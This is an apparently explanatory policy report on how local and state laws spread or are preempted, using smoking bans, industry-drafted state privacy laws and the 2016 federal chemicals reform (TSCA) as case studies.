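In a "snowball effect", each local law makes a state law more likely. Restaurant owners in a city with a ban may want their competitors in the next town to face the same rule. Legislators can also see how local laws have worked. Policymakers in New York were reassured that restaurants had survived in places with local laws and that the police had not been jailing smokers.

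A "pressure valve effect" occurs when local laws make a state law less likely. The places with the most determined campaigners usually act first. Once those people can eat and work in clean air, they have less reason to lobby for a state law, and legislators may decide that the problem is solved. People in towns without an ordinance then lose the allies who were best able to argue for them.

Shipan and Volden studied three kinds of rule between 1975 and 2000: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes outside their original packs, which made it harder for children to buy single cigarettes. They used event history analysis, which estimates the chance that an event will happen in a given year if it has not happened yet. Each of the 2,256 observations was one state in one year for one kind of rule, and a state left the data for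 a rule after adopting it. The main explanatory variable was the share of a state's population living in cities of more than 50,000 people that already had the local rule. Shipan and Volden also controlled for neighbouring states' laws, the Synar Amendment, smoking rates, tobacco growing, government ideology, and the strength of tobacco and health lobbies.

On average, local laws had no detectable effect. The result changed when Shipan and Volden took account of how professional each legislature was, using an index of roughly 0 to 1 based on salaries, staff and the length of sessions. In that model, the effect of local coverage on the log-odds of a state law (the logarithm of the odds that the state adopts one in a given year) is

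−4.54 + 14.03 × *p*,

where *p* is the professionalism score. In a legislature that scores zero, each additional 1% of the population living under a local rule cuts the odds of a state law by about 4%. The effect reaches zero at a score of 0.32 and is positive above that. The average score was only 0.20, and the pressure valve effect outweighed the snowball effect in just over half of the states.

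Legislators' salaries gave a similar result. For restaurant rules, Shipan and Volden estimated the chance that an otherwise average state would act in a given year:

| Legislator's annual salary (2000 dollars) | No residents under a local rule | Half of residents under a local rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Near zero |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Legislators with a full-time salary and staff have time to study what cities have done and may want to take credit for extending it. Part-time legislators with a crowded session have good reason to leave the subject to the cities. So poorly resourced legislators, whom Hertel-Fernandez found more likely to copy model bills, also seem less likely to build on their own cities' policies.

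The strength of health lobbies seemed to matter in the same way, but the evidence is weaker. Where health organisations were not among a state's twenty most influential lobbies, each additional 1% of local coverage cut the odds of a state law by over 3%. Where they were in the top ten, it raised the odds by just over 2%. But when Shipan and Volden analysed the three kinds of rule separately, this pattern was statistically significant only for out-of-pack sales, and not for smoking in restaurants or government buildings, the rules at the centre of most local campaigns. Their data on lobby influence also came from a single year, 1994.

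Another difficulty is that Shipan and Volden counted any state restriction on smoking in restaurants, from a required nonsmoking section to a total ban. A weak law that the industry had supported in order to override the cities would therefore count as an adoption, and could look like a success for local campaigning. They set preemption aside because too few states had adopted it to analyze its causes separately. Excluding the states that already preempted local rules did not change their results, but that does not show whether the new state laws were strong.

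They advised health groups in states with less professional legislatures not to rely on local campaigns alone, and to put more resources into the state capital. Groups that campaigned locally because they could not afford a state lobbyist would have struggled to follow this advice. A later study by the same two scholars with Pamela McCann found a similar pattern between the federal government and the states. In states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies, debate in Washington made state action less likely, perhaps because legislators hoped Congress would deal with the issue, according to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*

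### Why smoking suited local campaigns

Secondhand smoke was unusually easy for a small group to fight in a city council. People could see and smell it, and anyone who had worked a shift in a smoky restaurant could testify from experience. Volunteers lived in every city, so the campaign did not have to hire staff for each new venue. Councils did not need technical experts to write the rule, since the basic rule was no smoking indoors.

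Smoking bans also took little effort to enforce. According to a University of Kentucky fact sheet for campaigners, smoke-free laws are largely self-enforcing once a community understands the health risks. The city could require a sign on the door, and staff or other customers would usually notice a lit cigarette. A council that wanted AI developers to report serious incidents would have no comparable way to check whether they did, because the evidence would mostly be in the companies' own records.

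A local ban also protected everyone who worked or ate in that city even if the next city did nothing, and a restaurant could not avoid the ban by serving its local customers from another state. Each victory was therefore worth having on its own, which kept volunteers interested. A city cannot do much by itself about many other harms, such as pollution from upwind or a product that residents buy online.

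Even with these advantages, local action left many people out, because people benefit only if somebody in their own city organises. California's 1994 law on smoke-free workplaces restricted what cities could do but contained many exemptions. Localities could sometimes close these loopholes by regulating places such as outdoor dining areas and taxi stands. A study that Chakraborty and colleagues discuss identified 16 loopholes and found that localities had closed an average of six by 2018. The localities that closed the most were larger, richer and more urban, with a greater share of white residents.

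### How many states still override local rules

The federal health department (HHS) reports in *Eliminate policies in states, territories, and DC that preempt local tobacco control* that 31 states did so in 2023, its latest count, the same number as in 2018. Its target is zero. The count includes any state that preempts local rules on smoke-free air, young people's access to tobacco, or retail licences, so it is much larger than the number that preempt smoking restrictions.

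Chakraborty and colleagues studied smoking restrictions using tracking data from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 1999 to 2021. Eleven states preempted local rules on smoking in indoor workplaces throughout the period. Michigan and New Hampshire still preempted local rules for restaurants and bars in 2021, bringing the total that year to 13 states. Seven other states stopped preempting workplace rules between 2005 and 2009.

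The growth in local laws after repeal suggests that the preemption clauses had been holding cities back. In Illinois, two localities passed smoke-free workplace laws during preemption, and 27 did so after it ended in 2005. In Louisiana, none did so during preemption and 21 did afterward. Nevada and Rhode Island, however, had no local laws before or after repeal. Across the states, preemption was associated with about 0.37 fewer localities per state passing a workplace law each year. The model behind this estimate allowed for lasting differences between states, but a change in public opinion could have led to both repeal and new ordinances, so some of the increase might have happened without repeal.

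A state can preempt local smoking bans and still protect its residents well. America's Health Rankings reports the share of each state's population living under laws that ban smoking completely in restaurants, bars and other workplaces. In 2026 the share was 100% in six of the 13 preempting states: California, Connecticut, Michigan, South Dakota, Utah and Washington. These states had adopted strong rules themselves, so blocking stricter local rules made little difference to residents' protection. In six others (Florida, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, Tennessee and Virginia) the share was zero. North Carolina fell in between. The only other state at zero was Nevada, which had repealed its preemption of workplace rules in 2006.

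Across the country the share was 62.7%. By July 2026, 28 states and 1,228 cities and counties had complete bans covering all three kinds of place, according to the American Nonsmokers' Rights Foundation (2026). In Tennessee, health advocates had to persuade the state legislature before they could again ask city councils to regulate smoking in age-restricted venues. The legislature gave cities and counties that power in 2022, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation welcomed the change in *Better Tobacco Control Policy Starts Locally* (2022) as a way to protect musicians and bar workers in places like Nashville and Memphis.

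## Privacy: the spread of similar laws across US states

Technology companies have had some of the same trouble with privacy laws that cigarette makers had with smoking bans. Many state legislatures might pass a law, and the companies cannot be sure of winning in all of them. Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law to override the states. The companies have responded mainly by supplying legislatures with a bill that the industry can accept.

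California acted first. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a campaign to put a privacy measure on the state ballot and gathered more than 600,000 signatures. California's legislature cannot easily amend a measure once voters have passed it, so companies that disliked this one had reason to prefer a bill. Legislators wrote one in about a week and passed it on 28 June, the last day on which Mactaggart could withdraw his measure, which he did. The California Consumer Privacy Act gave residents the right to see and delete the data companies held on them and to stop its sale. In return for the bill, Mactaggart gave up the ballot measure's broader right to sue, which covered many more kinds of violation than the act did.

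In 2020 voters passed a second Mactaggart measure, which strengthened the act and created an enforcement agency, now called CalPrivacy. It is the only state agency of its kind, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Agency Girds for Fight Over Federal Data Privacy Bill*. Some people outside California also benefited. Amazon had opposed the 2018 act, but in 2020 it began letting customers anywhere in the United States request their data, according to Pixel Envy's *The Amazon Lobbyists Fighting Against Consumer Privacy Protections*.

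### Virginia's alternative

In 2021, Virginia became the second state with a comprehensive privacy law, one that covers personal data in general rather than a single field such as health. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a report by the consumer advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, traces the law's text to a Washington State bill that lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft had worked to weaken in 2019. The bill failed in Washington. An Amazon lobbyist then gave a version of it to a Virginia senator, and Virginia's legislature passed it about six weeks after it was introduced.

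| | California, as amended | Virginia, as passed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Individuals, but only over certain data breaches | Only the state |
| Who enforces | The privacy agency and the attorney general | The attorney general, after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem |
| Opt-in or opt-out | Opt-out of the sale and sharing of data, which a browser signal can do automatically; opt-in for under-16s | Opt-out of sale, targeted advertising and some profiling, one company at a time; opt-in for sensitive data |
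| Limits on collection | Purposes that consumers would expect or have agreed to | Purposes that the company has disclosed |
| Detailed regulations | The agency can write them | No one has authority to write them |

State limits on data collection are worded similarly but work quite differently. Suppose a torch app records its users' location and sells it to advertisers. In Virginia, the company can justify collecting the data by naming advertising as a purpose in its privacy policy, which few people will read. In California, it also has to consider whether users would expect a torch app to track them.

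Opting out is easier in California too. A Virginian who wants to stop the sale of personal data may have to contact hundreds of companies, while a Californian can set a browser to send the request to every website. Businesses must honour this request, unlike Do Not Track, an earlier signal that websites could ignore. But Virginia's law is stricter about sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A company there needs consent before using it, whereas a Californian has to ask the company to limit its use.

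### Who wrote the laws

The 2021 Reuters investigation *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* gives the most detailed account of Amazon's role, using the company's confidential documents. It found that Amazon had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. In California, Amazon stifled bills on voice recordings from devices like its Alexa speakers. In Washington, it won so many exemptions from a 2017 law on biometric data, such as face scans, that the law had little or no effect. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to take credit when they write to their managers, so some of these bills might have failed anyway. The evidence of Amazon's influence is stronger in Virginia, where the company wrote the bill's text.

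Amazon raised its political donations in Virginia from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020, according to *Amazon has Been Lobbying Hard Against Privacy Protections*, the software company Private Internet Access's summary of the investigation. The summary adds that consumer advocates took no part in drafting the state's privacy bill and learned of it only shortly before it passed. Some groups tried to stop it, including EFF, a digital-rights organisation, which asked Virginians to send comments before a House committee met on 15 February. By then only a few weeks were left, and few legislators voted against the bill.

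Reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, looked for the same text elsewhere. *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (2021) compared bills, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states and found that 14 had bills that followed the Virginia framework or were weaker. A year later, the reporters extended the review to all 31 states that had considered privacy bills since 2021. Legislators told them that companies had also supplied draft language in Utah, Washington and Minnesota, according to the version republished by The Next Web (2022). The reporters counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms working for five large technology companies and their trade groups, probably an undercount because many states keep poor records.

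According to Public Citizen, citing The Markup's findings, TechNet, a trade association partly funded by Amazon, Google and Meta, testified or sent written comments in at least ten states between 2021 and 2022, more than any other organisation. Advocates had nothing comparable, and Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group to ask for stronger protections at Utah's public hearings.

Similar wording does not prove that lobbying caused a law to pass, since a state legislature with few staff may simply copy a neighbour's law. However, several legislators have described direct pressure. Sara Love, who sponsored Maryland's privacy law, testified that an industry coalition sent back her whole bill with changes that would have turned it into Virginia's or Delaware's. Whitney Westerfield, a Republican senator in Kentucky, said that everyone told him to follow Virginia but nobody could explain why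 Virginia was the model.

Industry groups also adjusted the template to each state's politics. In Democratic states they came to favour Connecticut's 2022 law, which resembles Virginia's but requires companies to honour browser opt-out signals. The sponsor of Connecticut's law had started with a stronger bill that let consumers sue. In Montana, a lobbyist told Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, that companies would find the Connecticut version too difficult and urged him to use something closer to Virginia's. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist testify in Maryland that industry would be happy with the Connecticut version. He strengthened his bill and told a reporter that the lobbyist had treated Montanans like "rural backwoods folks".

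By the end of 2024, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah had passed versions of the Virginia law. OpenAI has since said it copied this approach for AI laws.

### What the scorecards measure

EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and U.S. PIRG Education Fund grade these laws. In their first scorecard six of 14 laws received an F, as LexisNexis (2025) reports. The latest, from January 2025, covers 19 laws:

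| Grade | States |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | California (69 points), Maryland (52) |
| C | Colorado, New Jersey, Minnesota, Oregon, Delaware |
| D | Connecticut, New Hampshire, Montana |
| F | Rhode Island, Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Virginia, Utah, Tennessee, Iowa |

The basic criteria add up to 100 points. Public enforcement and rule-making are worth 22 points. A private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation, is worth 14, as is data minimisation, which limits companies to the data they need. The other half covers topics such as profiling, discrimination, deceptive design and the definitions of key terms. A state can also earn bonus points, including ten for an independent privacy agency. Virginia scored 11 and Iowa 4.

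Both groups lobby for the provisions they reward with higher grades. EPIC and Consumer Reports have also written a model bill that adds stronger protections to Connecticut's law. A low grade therefore means that a law falls far short of what these advocates want. The grades are a fair guide to who prevailed in the drafting, but not to how well a law protects people's data in practice, because the groups graded the text of each law and any regulations, not enforcement. Texas received an F, yet its attorney general used the law in January 2025 to sue the insurer Allstate over collecting drivers' location data through phone apps.

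Experts can judge the same law differently. When Vermont passed a privacy law in June 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that technology companies help to fund, ranked it among the broadest in the country (*Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts*). EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against the bill because they hoped to get stronger protections later, according to EPIC's *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill* (2026).

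### The argument for uniform rules

Oklahoma, Alabama and Louisiana also passed comprehensive laws in 2026, bringing the total to 23 states. Mayer Brown's *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026) counts 24, probably because it includes a Florida law that applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents Google, Apple and other companies, says that differences in definitions, exemptions and consent rules raise costs for any business that operates nationally. It wants a single federal framework (Jones 2026, *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation*). Small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the cost of legal advice on twenty-three laws. TechNet told a Minnesota legislator in 2024 that each new concept or change of definition could also confuse consumers. This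 argument has some merit, since people can hardly use a right if they do not know whether their state grants it.

EPIC replies in *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) that large companies already cope with different state laws on tax and the environment, and that industry lobbying for weak bills created the patchwork. The legal scholar Daniel Solove finds more similarities than differences among the laws, and notes in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) that most of them aim to exempt small businesses. The similarities weaken the claim that companies face dozens of unrelated systems, although even small differences can require legal advice.

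A company that wanted uniformity above all could follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as Amazon did with customers' access to their own data. Industry groups have instead asked strict states to move towards the template. Cost explains why they want one rule, but not why that rule should exclude private lawsuits. Still, the template has given people in states with small legislatures some rights to see, correct and delete their data that they might otherwise have waited years to get.

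### Illinois, Maryland, Vermont and Maine

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before most companies took an interest in the subject. Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay by fingerprint, had gone bankrupt, and people worried about what would happen to its records. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union supported the bill, which met little opposition. The law required companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and it let people sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one.

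Facial recognition became valuable to social networks a few years later, and by then the advocates were defending existing law. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle one case. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had built a facial search engine using online photographs, settled another by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. Illinois residents and their lawyers thus gained protection for people in every state without needing a state official to bring the case.

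The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act shows why companies fear private lawsuits. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan of an employee's fingerprint could be a separate violation. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion. Legislators changed the law the next year so that each person could recover only once for repeated scans by the same company.

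Maryland's advocates had to overcome an industry that was already organised. The state's 2024 law is based on the Connecticut template but allows a company to collect only the data it reasonably needs to provide the product or service a customer has requested, so the torch app could no longer justify tracking its users by disclosing the tracking. The law also bans selling sensitive data and targeting advertising at minors. Individuals still cannot sue. Love said she had not seen such heavy lobbying in her six years as a legislator, and that it made her colleagues more determined to pass something that mattered.

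Vermont's legislature went further that year, combining similar restrictions on collection with a limited private right of action. Monique Priestley, the sponsor, invited legislators from Maine, Maryland, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Montana to testify about the lobbying they had faced. This gave Vermont legislators some of the knowledge that a trade association gains by working in many states. On the industry side, a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, which represents companies including Amazon and Meta, held weekly calls with Vermont business groups to organise opposition.

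The bill passed the House unanimously, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, saying among other things that private lawsuits would make Vermont a national outlier. The Senate fell a few votes short of overriding the veto. The law that Scott signed in 2026 leaves enforcement to the attorney general and ties data collection to the purposes a company discloses. Legislators added a statement that they would consider allowing private lawsuits if the attorney general did not receive enough money to enforce the law.

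Similar concessions did not get a privacy law passed in Maine. In 2024 a committee spent more than 30 hours comparing a strong bill from Democratic Representative Maggie O'Neil with a rival bill based on Connecticut's law. It chose O'Neil's but removed the right to sue. The House passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it 18 to 15, according to StateScoop's *Maine fails to pass ambitious consumer data privacy act*. O'Neil had reached the legislature's term limit, so the next attempt needed another sponsor. A new bill modelled on Maryland's law passed the Senate 18 to 14 in April 2026, according to the Maine Senate's *Roll Call #895* (2026), but fell five votes short in its final House vote. That bill had never included a private right of action, according to Verrill's *Maine’s House of Representatives Adopts Comprehensive Privacy Act* (2026), so its opponents had objections other than lawsuits.

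Advocates in Maryland, Vermont and Maine all had a stronger text than the industry's and a sponsor willing to reject the industry's version. Maine's 2024 bill borrowed heavily from a 2022 federal proposal, and its 2026 bill borrowed from Maryland. In Utah, the sponsor worked from a company draft, and only one group asked for more. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, studied seven states, including Utah and Maine, and describes lobbyists overwhelming small, understaffed legislatures.

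A determined sponsor was not enough to pass a strong law. Westerfield promoted a strong bill in Kentucky for several years and got it through the Senate in 2023, but the state chamber of commerce worked against it in the House, and Kentucky later passed a Virginia-style law. Maine's bills failed by a handful of votes and Vermont's because of one governor, so it would be unwise to read too much into Maryland's success. The California and Illinois cases suggest that having enough money to threaten a ballot measure and starting early also helped, but most advocates in other states had neither advantage.

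### California and the federal bills

A strong state law gives that state's representatives a reason to oppose a federal law that would limit how strict state laws can be. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, proposed in 2022, would have limited data collection and given individuals a right to sue, but it would also have overridden state privacy laws, with some exceptions. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2. Both votes against came from California Democrats, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House and also a representative from California, said that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as California's laws. The full House never voted on the bill.

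For someone in Virginia or Utah, the bill would have been a large improvement. Even Californians would have gained a wider right to sue, but their legislature and voters would have lost much of their power to strengthen the rules later. California had 53 of the 435 seats in the House, and the Speaker represented a California district, while people in states with weak laws had nobody as powerful to insist on a vote.

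In 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, both from Washington State, introduced the American Privacy Rights Act. Like the earlier bill, it would have overridden many state laws, and California's privacy agency opposed both. David Saunders, a privacy lawyer interviewed in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026), says that some past efforts failed because legislators from California and other states would not support preemption. The 2024 bill never came to a vote in the full committee, at least partly because of a dispute over its anti-discrimination provisions, according to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund.

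House Republicans introduced a weaker bill, the SECURE Data Act, in April 2026. It would override state laws that relate to its provisions, which could include California's system for deleting data from many brokers with one request, according to Security Boulevard's *Hey Rocky Watch Me Pull a Rabbit Out of My Hat* (2026). CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Releases Letter Opposing the SECURE Data Act* (2026) describes a letter in which California's privacy agency asked Congress to set a minimum standard instead. By June the agency had joined a coalition of 18 attorneys general and state agencies against the bill. In their joint letter, the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *SECURE Data Act Letter* (2026), they argue that preemption would freeze privacy law until Congress chose to update it.

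Four people testified on the bill before a House subcommittee on 3 June, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). They were a software trade association's managing director, the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, a lawyer who had led privacy enforcement in Texas, and EPIC's deputy director. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that the bill's backers called it a sensible extension of the nearly two dozen state laws already in force. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) quotes Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber telling the subcommittee that "the model is proven". So each state that adopted the industry's template also gave the template's supporters another precedent for a federal ceiling at about the same level.

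Congress had not passed a privacy law by late November 2026. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan in September that no bipartisan bill had any real momentum, but he expected the SECURE Data Act to shape later debates.

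## Chemicals: state restrictions and the federal law of 2016

In 2016 chemical manufacturers got a federal law that can override state laws, and in return they accepted a stronger federal regulator. Technology companies have not yet got such a law on privacy. For decades the chemical manufacturers had seen little need for a stronger regulator. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the main American law on industrial chemicals, gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) little usable power over chemicals already on sale.

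### Why the 1976 act restricted so few chemicals

Some 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA began reviewing new ones in 1979, and companies could keep selling them without showing that they were safe. To restrict one, EPA had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk", weigh the cost of acting, and choose the least burdensome measure that would address the risk. EPA could order a manufacturer to test a chemical, but it usually needed some evidence of danger first, and testing was often the best way to get that evidence.

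In 1989, after ten years of preparation, EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a proven cause of cancer. Two years later a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because EPA had not shown that milder measures would fail. The agency did not complete another ban under that part of the act before 2016. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976.

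In the meantime, the original preemption clause, the U.S. Code's *§ 2617. Preemption*, let states regulate any chemical unless EPA had issued certain rules about it. Even then, a state could ban the chemical's use within its borders.

California banned two widely used flame retardants in 2003. The only American manufacturer agreed within months to stop making them, so people in other states benefited too. According to Clean Water Action's *Healthy Legacy Minnesota Policy Victories*, Minnesota was the first state to ban the chemical BPA in baby bottles and the first to ban formaldehyde-releasing chemicals in children's shampoo. Safer States, an alliance of environmental health groups that work in state capitals, helped spread such laws. Its members share research, bill text and news of the arguments companies have used elsewhere. This makes it easier for a small group to start work in a new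 capital, much as the privacy template does for industry lobbyists.

Some state laws required companies to report listed chemicals in their products, including contaminants above about 100 parts per million, while others required a study of safer alternatives or let the state order a chemical's removal. *Green Chemistry in 2017* (2017), by the law firm Keller and Heckman, attributed the growth of these laws at least partly to a federal system that many people thought outmoded. In 2009 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, published principles for modernising the 1976 act. A federal regulator that the public trusted would give state legislators less reason to pass bans, and a new federal law could also limit their power to do so.

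### The bargain

Negotiators argued for years about how far that limit should go. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Preemption in Proposed Amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2015), one Senate bill would have stopped states from adopting new restrictions while EPA assessed a chemical, possibly for several years. Another would have removed the act's express preemption. The Environmental Defense Fund, a large national group, backed the eventual compromise, but some state-level campaigners thought it conceded too much.

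The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act became law on 22 June 2016. It requires EPA to evaluate existing chemicals by fixed deadlines and to judge their risks without considering cost. EPA can order tests more easily, and it no longer has to prove that a restriction is the least burdensome one available.

In exchange, the states lost some of their authority, though the U.S. Code lists many exceptions. A state can keep enforcing any restriction on a specific chemical that it adopted before 22 April 2016. It can also take new action under a state law that was in force on 31 August 2003. This second exception protects California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. States that had legislated early therefore kept more freedom than states where campaigners had not yet succeeded.

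States can also make companies disclose information that federal rules don't require. They keep most of their authority over air, water and waste, and they can copy a federal restriction exactly if their penalties are no heavier than the federal ones. People who have been harmed can still sue under state law.

Whether other state restrictions are allowed depends mostly on when the state adopted them. After EPA gives a chemical high priority, it publishes the scope of its evaluation, which lists the uses and risks it will study. From that date, states cannot adopt new restrictions on those uses and risks, although older ones stay in force. This bar, called pause preemption, ends when EPA publishes the evaluation or when its legal deadline expires, whichever comes first.

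The 2016 law creates a lasting override of state restrictions on a chemical only if EPA finds that the chemical poses no unreasonable risk or issues a final rule restricting it. The override covers only the uses and risks that EPA addressed, so state restrictions on other uses or risks survive. Because a finding of no unreasonable risk also overrides state restrictions, a state can lose its ban without a federal restriction replacing it.

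A state can seek a waiver at either stage, but the terms differ. During the pause, EPA must grant one if the state has a concern based on peer-reviewed science and its rule would neither unduly burden interstate commerce nor break federal law. EPA has 110 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the state gets its waiver automatically ten days later, and the waiver lasts until EPA publishes its evaluation. After a lasting override, EPA may refuse a waiver, and the state has to show "compelling conditions" and satisfy stricter scientific tests. EPA then has 180 days to decide, and the state does not get a waiver automatically if EPA misses that deadline. Only a state or local government can apply, so a citizens' group would need officials willing to prepare the case on its behalf.

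### Formaldehyde

Manufacturers use formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, in products such as glues, pressed wood and textiles. It was one of 20 chemicals that EPA gave high priority in December 2019, and its progress shows how the timetable works in practice.

| Date | What happened federally | What a state could do about the uses under study |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | EPA gave formaldehyde high priority | Adopt new restrictions |
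| September 2020 | EPA gave notice of the final scope | Enforce existing restrictions, but adopt new ones only with a waiver |
| End of 2022, or mid-2023 with an extension | The deadline for the evaluation passed | Adopt new restrictions again |
| December 2024 | EPA found an unreasonable risk | The same, because no federal restriction was yet in force |
| When a final rule takes effect | EPA restricts some or all uses | Keep restrictions that qualify for an exception or a later waiver |

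EPA's three years to evaluate formaldehyde began when it gave the chemical high priority, according to the American Chemistry Council's *TSCA Timeline*, but the pause on new state restrictions began only with the scope notice of 4 September 2020. The pause therefore lasted a little over two years, or nearly three if EPA used its six-month extension. EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* gives a completion date five years after the evaluation began. Because EPA missed its deadline, states regained the power to act well before it finished.

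In December 2025 EPA proposed changes to its calculations for formaldehyde, but it still considered the chemical an unreasonable risk and was preparing a proposed rule (EPA 2025). When a final rule takes effect, Minnesota can keep its 2013 ban on formaldehyde in products for children's bodies, because the ban predates April 2016. Many of those products are also cosmetics, which the federal act does not cover. New York passed its ban on formaldehyde in children's products after April 2016, and could lose it if the federal rule covers the same uses.

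An affected company would normally have to go to court to enforce the pause, because EPA does not settle disputes about whether a particular state law is preempted, according to the agency's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. Massachusetts banned 11 flame retardants on 1 January 2021, after eight years of campaigning in which scientists testified at multiple hearings, according to Silent Spring Institute's *Massachusetts bans flame retardants in consumer products*. At least one of them, TCEP, was among the 20 high-priority chemicals, so the ban on it appears to have fallen within the pause.

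### Whether the states gained or lost

One reading of the 2016 act is that state pressure won Americans a better national law. The industry had been content with the old law until state bans multiplied. Under the new one, EPA in 2024 banned the remaining uses of the only type of asbestos still entering the country, as well as the solvent trichloroethylene and most uses of another, methylene chloride. Some of these rules have since faced delays or lawsuits, but they would protect people even in states that had never passed a chemicals law and had no strong group to demand one.

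Besides state bans, the industry faced pressure from large retailers, which had begun to reject some chemicals, and from European law, which already required American exporters to supply safety data. It is hard to say how much of the federal reform the states caused.

Critics of the bargain say that states gave up their power to act first in exchange for a federal programme that a later administration could weaken. Keller and Heckman expected in 2017 that the new act might eventually slow or halt the spread of state requirements. So far, however, state laws on PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals that manufacturers use to repel water, oil and stains, have continued to spread.

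EWG's *How a new House bill could gut state protections from harmful chemicals* (2026), an analysis by an environmental campaign group, lists six states that ban PFAS in textiles and ten that ban them in firefighting foam. In 2021, Maine passed the first law banning nearly all avoidable uses of PFAS. Minnesota followed in 2023 with Amara's Law, named after Amara Strande, a young woman with a rare liver cancer who had testified for it. Its first bans, on eleven kinds of product, took effect in 2025, and most other uses are allowed until 2032. Also in 2023, Washington State adopted restrictions on several chemicals, including PFAS in carpets, according to its Department of Ecology's *Concise Explanatory Statement* (2023).

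The PFAS laws escaped the override mainly because EPA had not acted. Preemption applies chemical by chemical, and there are thousands of PFAS. A state can ban the whole class in one law, but EPA would have to evaluate a particular substance before it could displace even part of that ban. Congress also exempted from the pause the first ten chemicals EPA evaluated and any evaluation a manufacturer requests. The critics' fear has therefore had little chance to come true. Legislators may have decided against introducing some bills because they expected a federal override, but those cases are hard to count.

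State laws have also helped the federal regulator. New York limits 1,4-dioxane, a probable carcinogen, in cleaning and personal care products, and manufacturers that needed more time to comply had to apply to the state for a waiver. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, EPA took most of the exposure estimates in its revised evaluation of the chemical from the state's database of those waivers. If a federal override had come before the state law, EPA would not have had that data.

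### The attempt to reopen the act

The 2016 act let EPA charge the industry fees for only ten years. Legislators would have to revisit the law in 2026 whatever they thought of it, so manufacturers had a fixed date to ask for changes. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Ready Plan for Changes to Commercial Chemicals Law* (2025) reports that Gary Palmer, the Republican chair of the House environment subcommittee, mentioned a planned bill at a US Chamber of Commerce forum in October 2025. House Republicans released their draft the following January, and Senate Republicans released a narrower one in February.

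The House draft would leave the preemption clause as it is but change how EPA makes the findings that trigger it. EPA now has to consider any use of a chemical that it can reasonably foresee. Under the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion draft of legislation to modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), it would consider a foreseen use only if that use was "more likely than not" to happen. EWG gives the example of firefighting foam. EPA might assume that airports would contain the foam, ignore the chance of a leak, and find that some PFAS in it posed no unreasonable risk. That finding could override state bans on those chemicals in foam. The example is hypothetical and comes from a group that opposes the draft, but it follows from how the act works, so weakening EPA's review would also weaken states' power to restrict chemicals.

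The Senate draft dealt mostly with how EPA approves new chemicals. The law firm Wiley, in its comparison *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), considered it notable that the draft did not address existing chemicals or preemption, given the growing number of state restrictions. Environmental groups called the draft "worse than we could have imagined", according to Borst's *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill* (2026).

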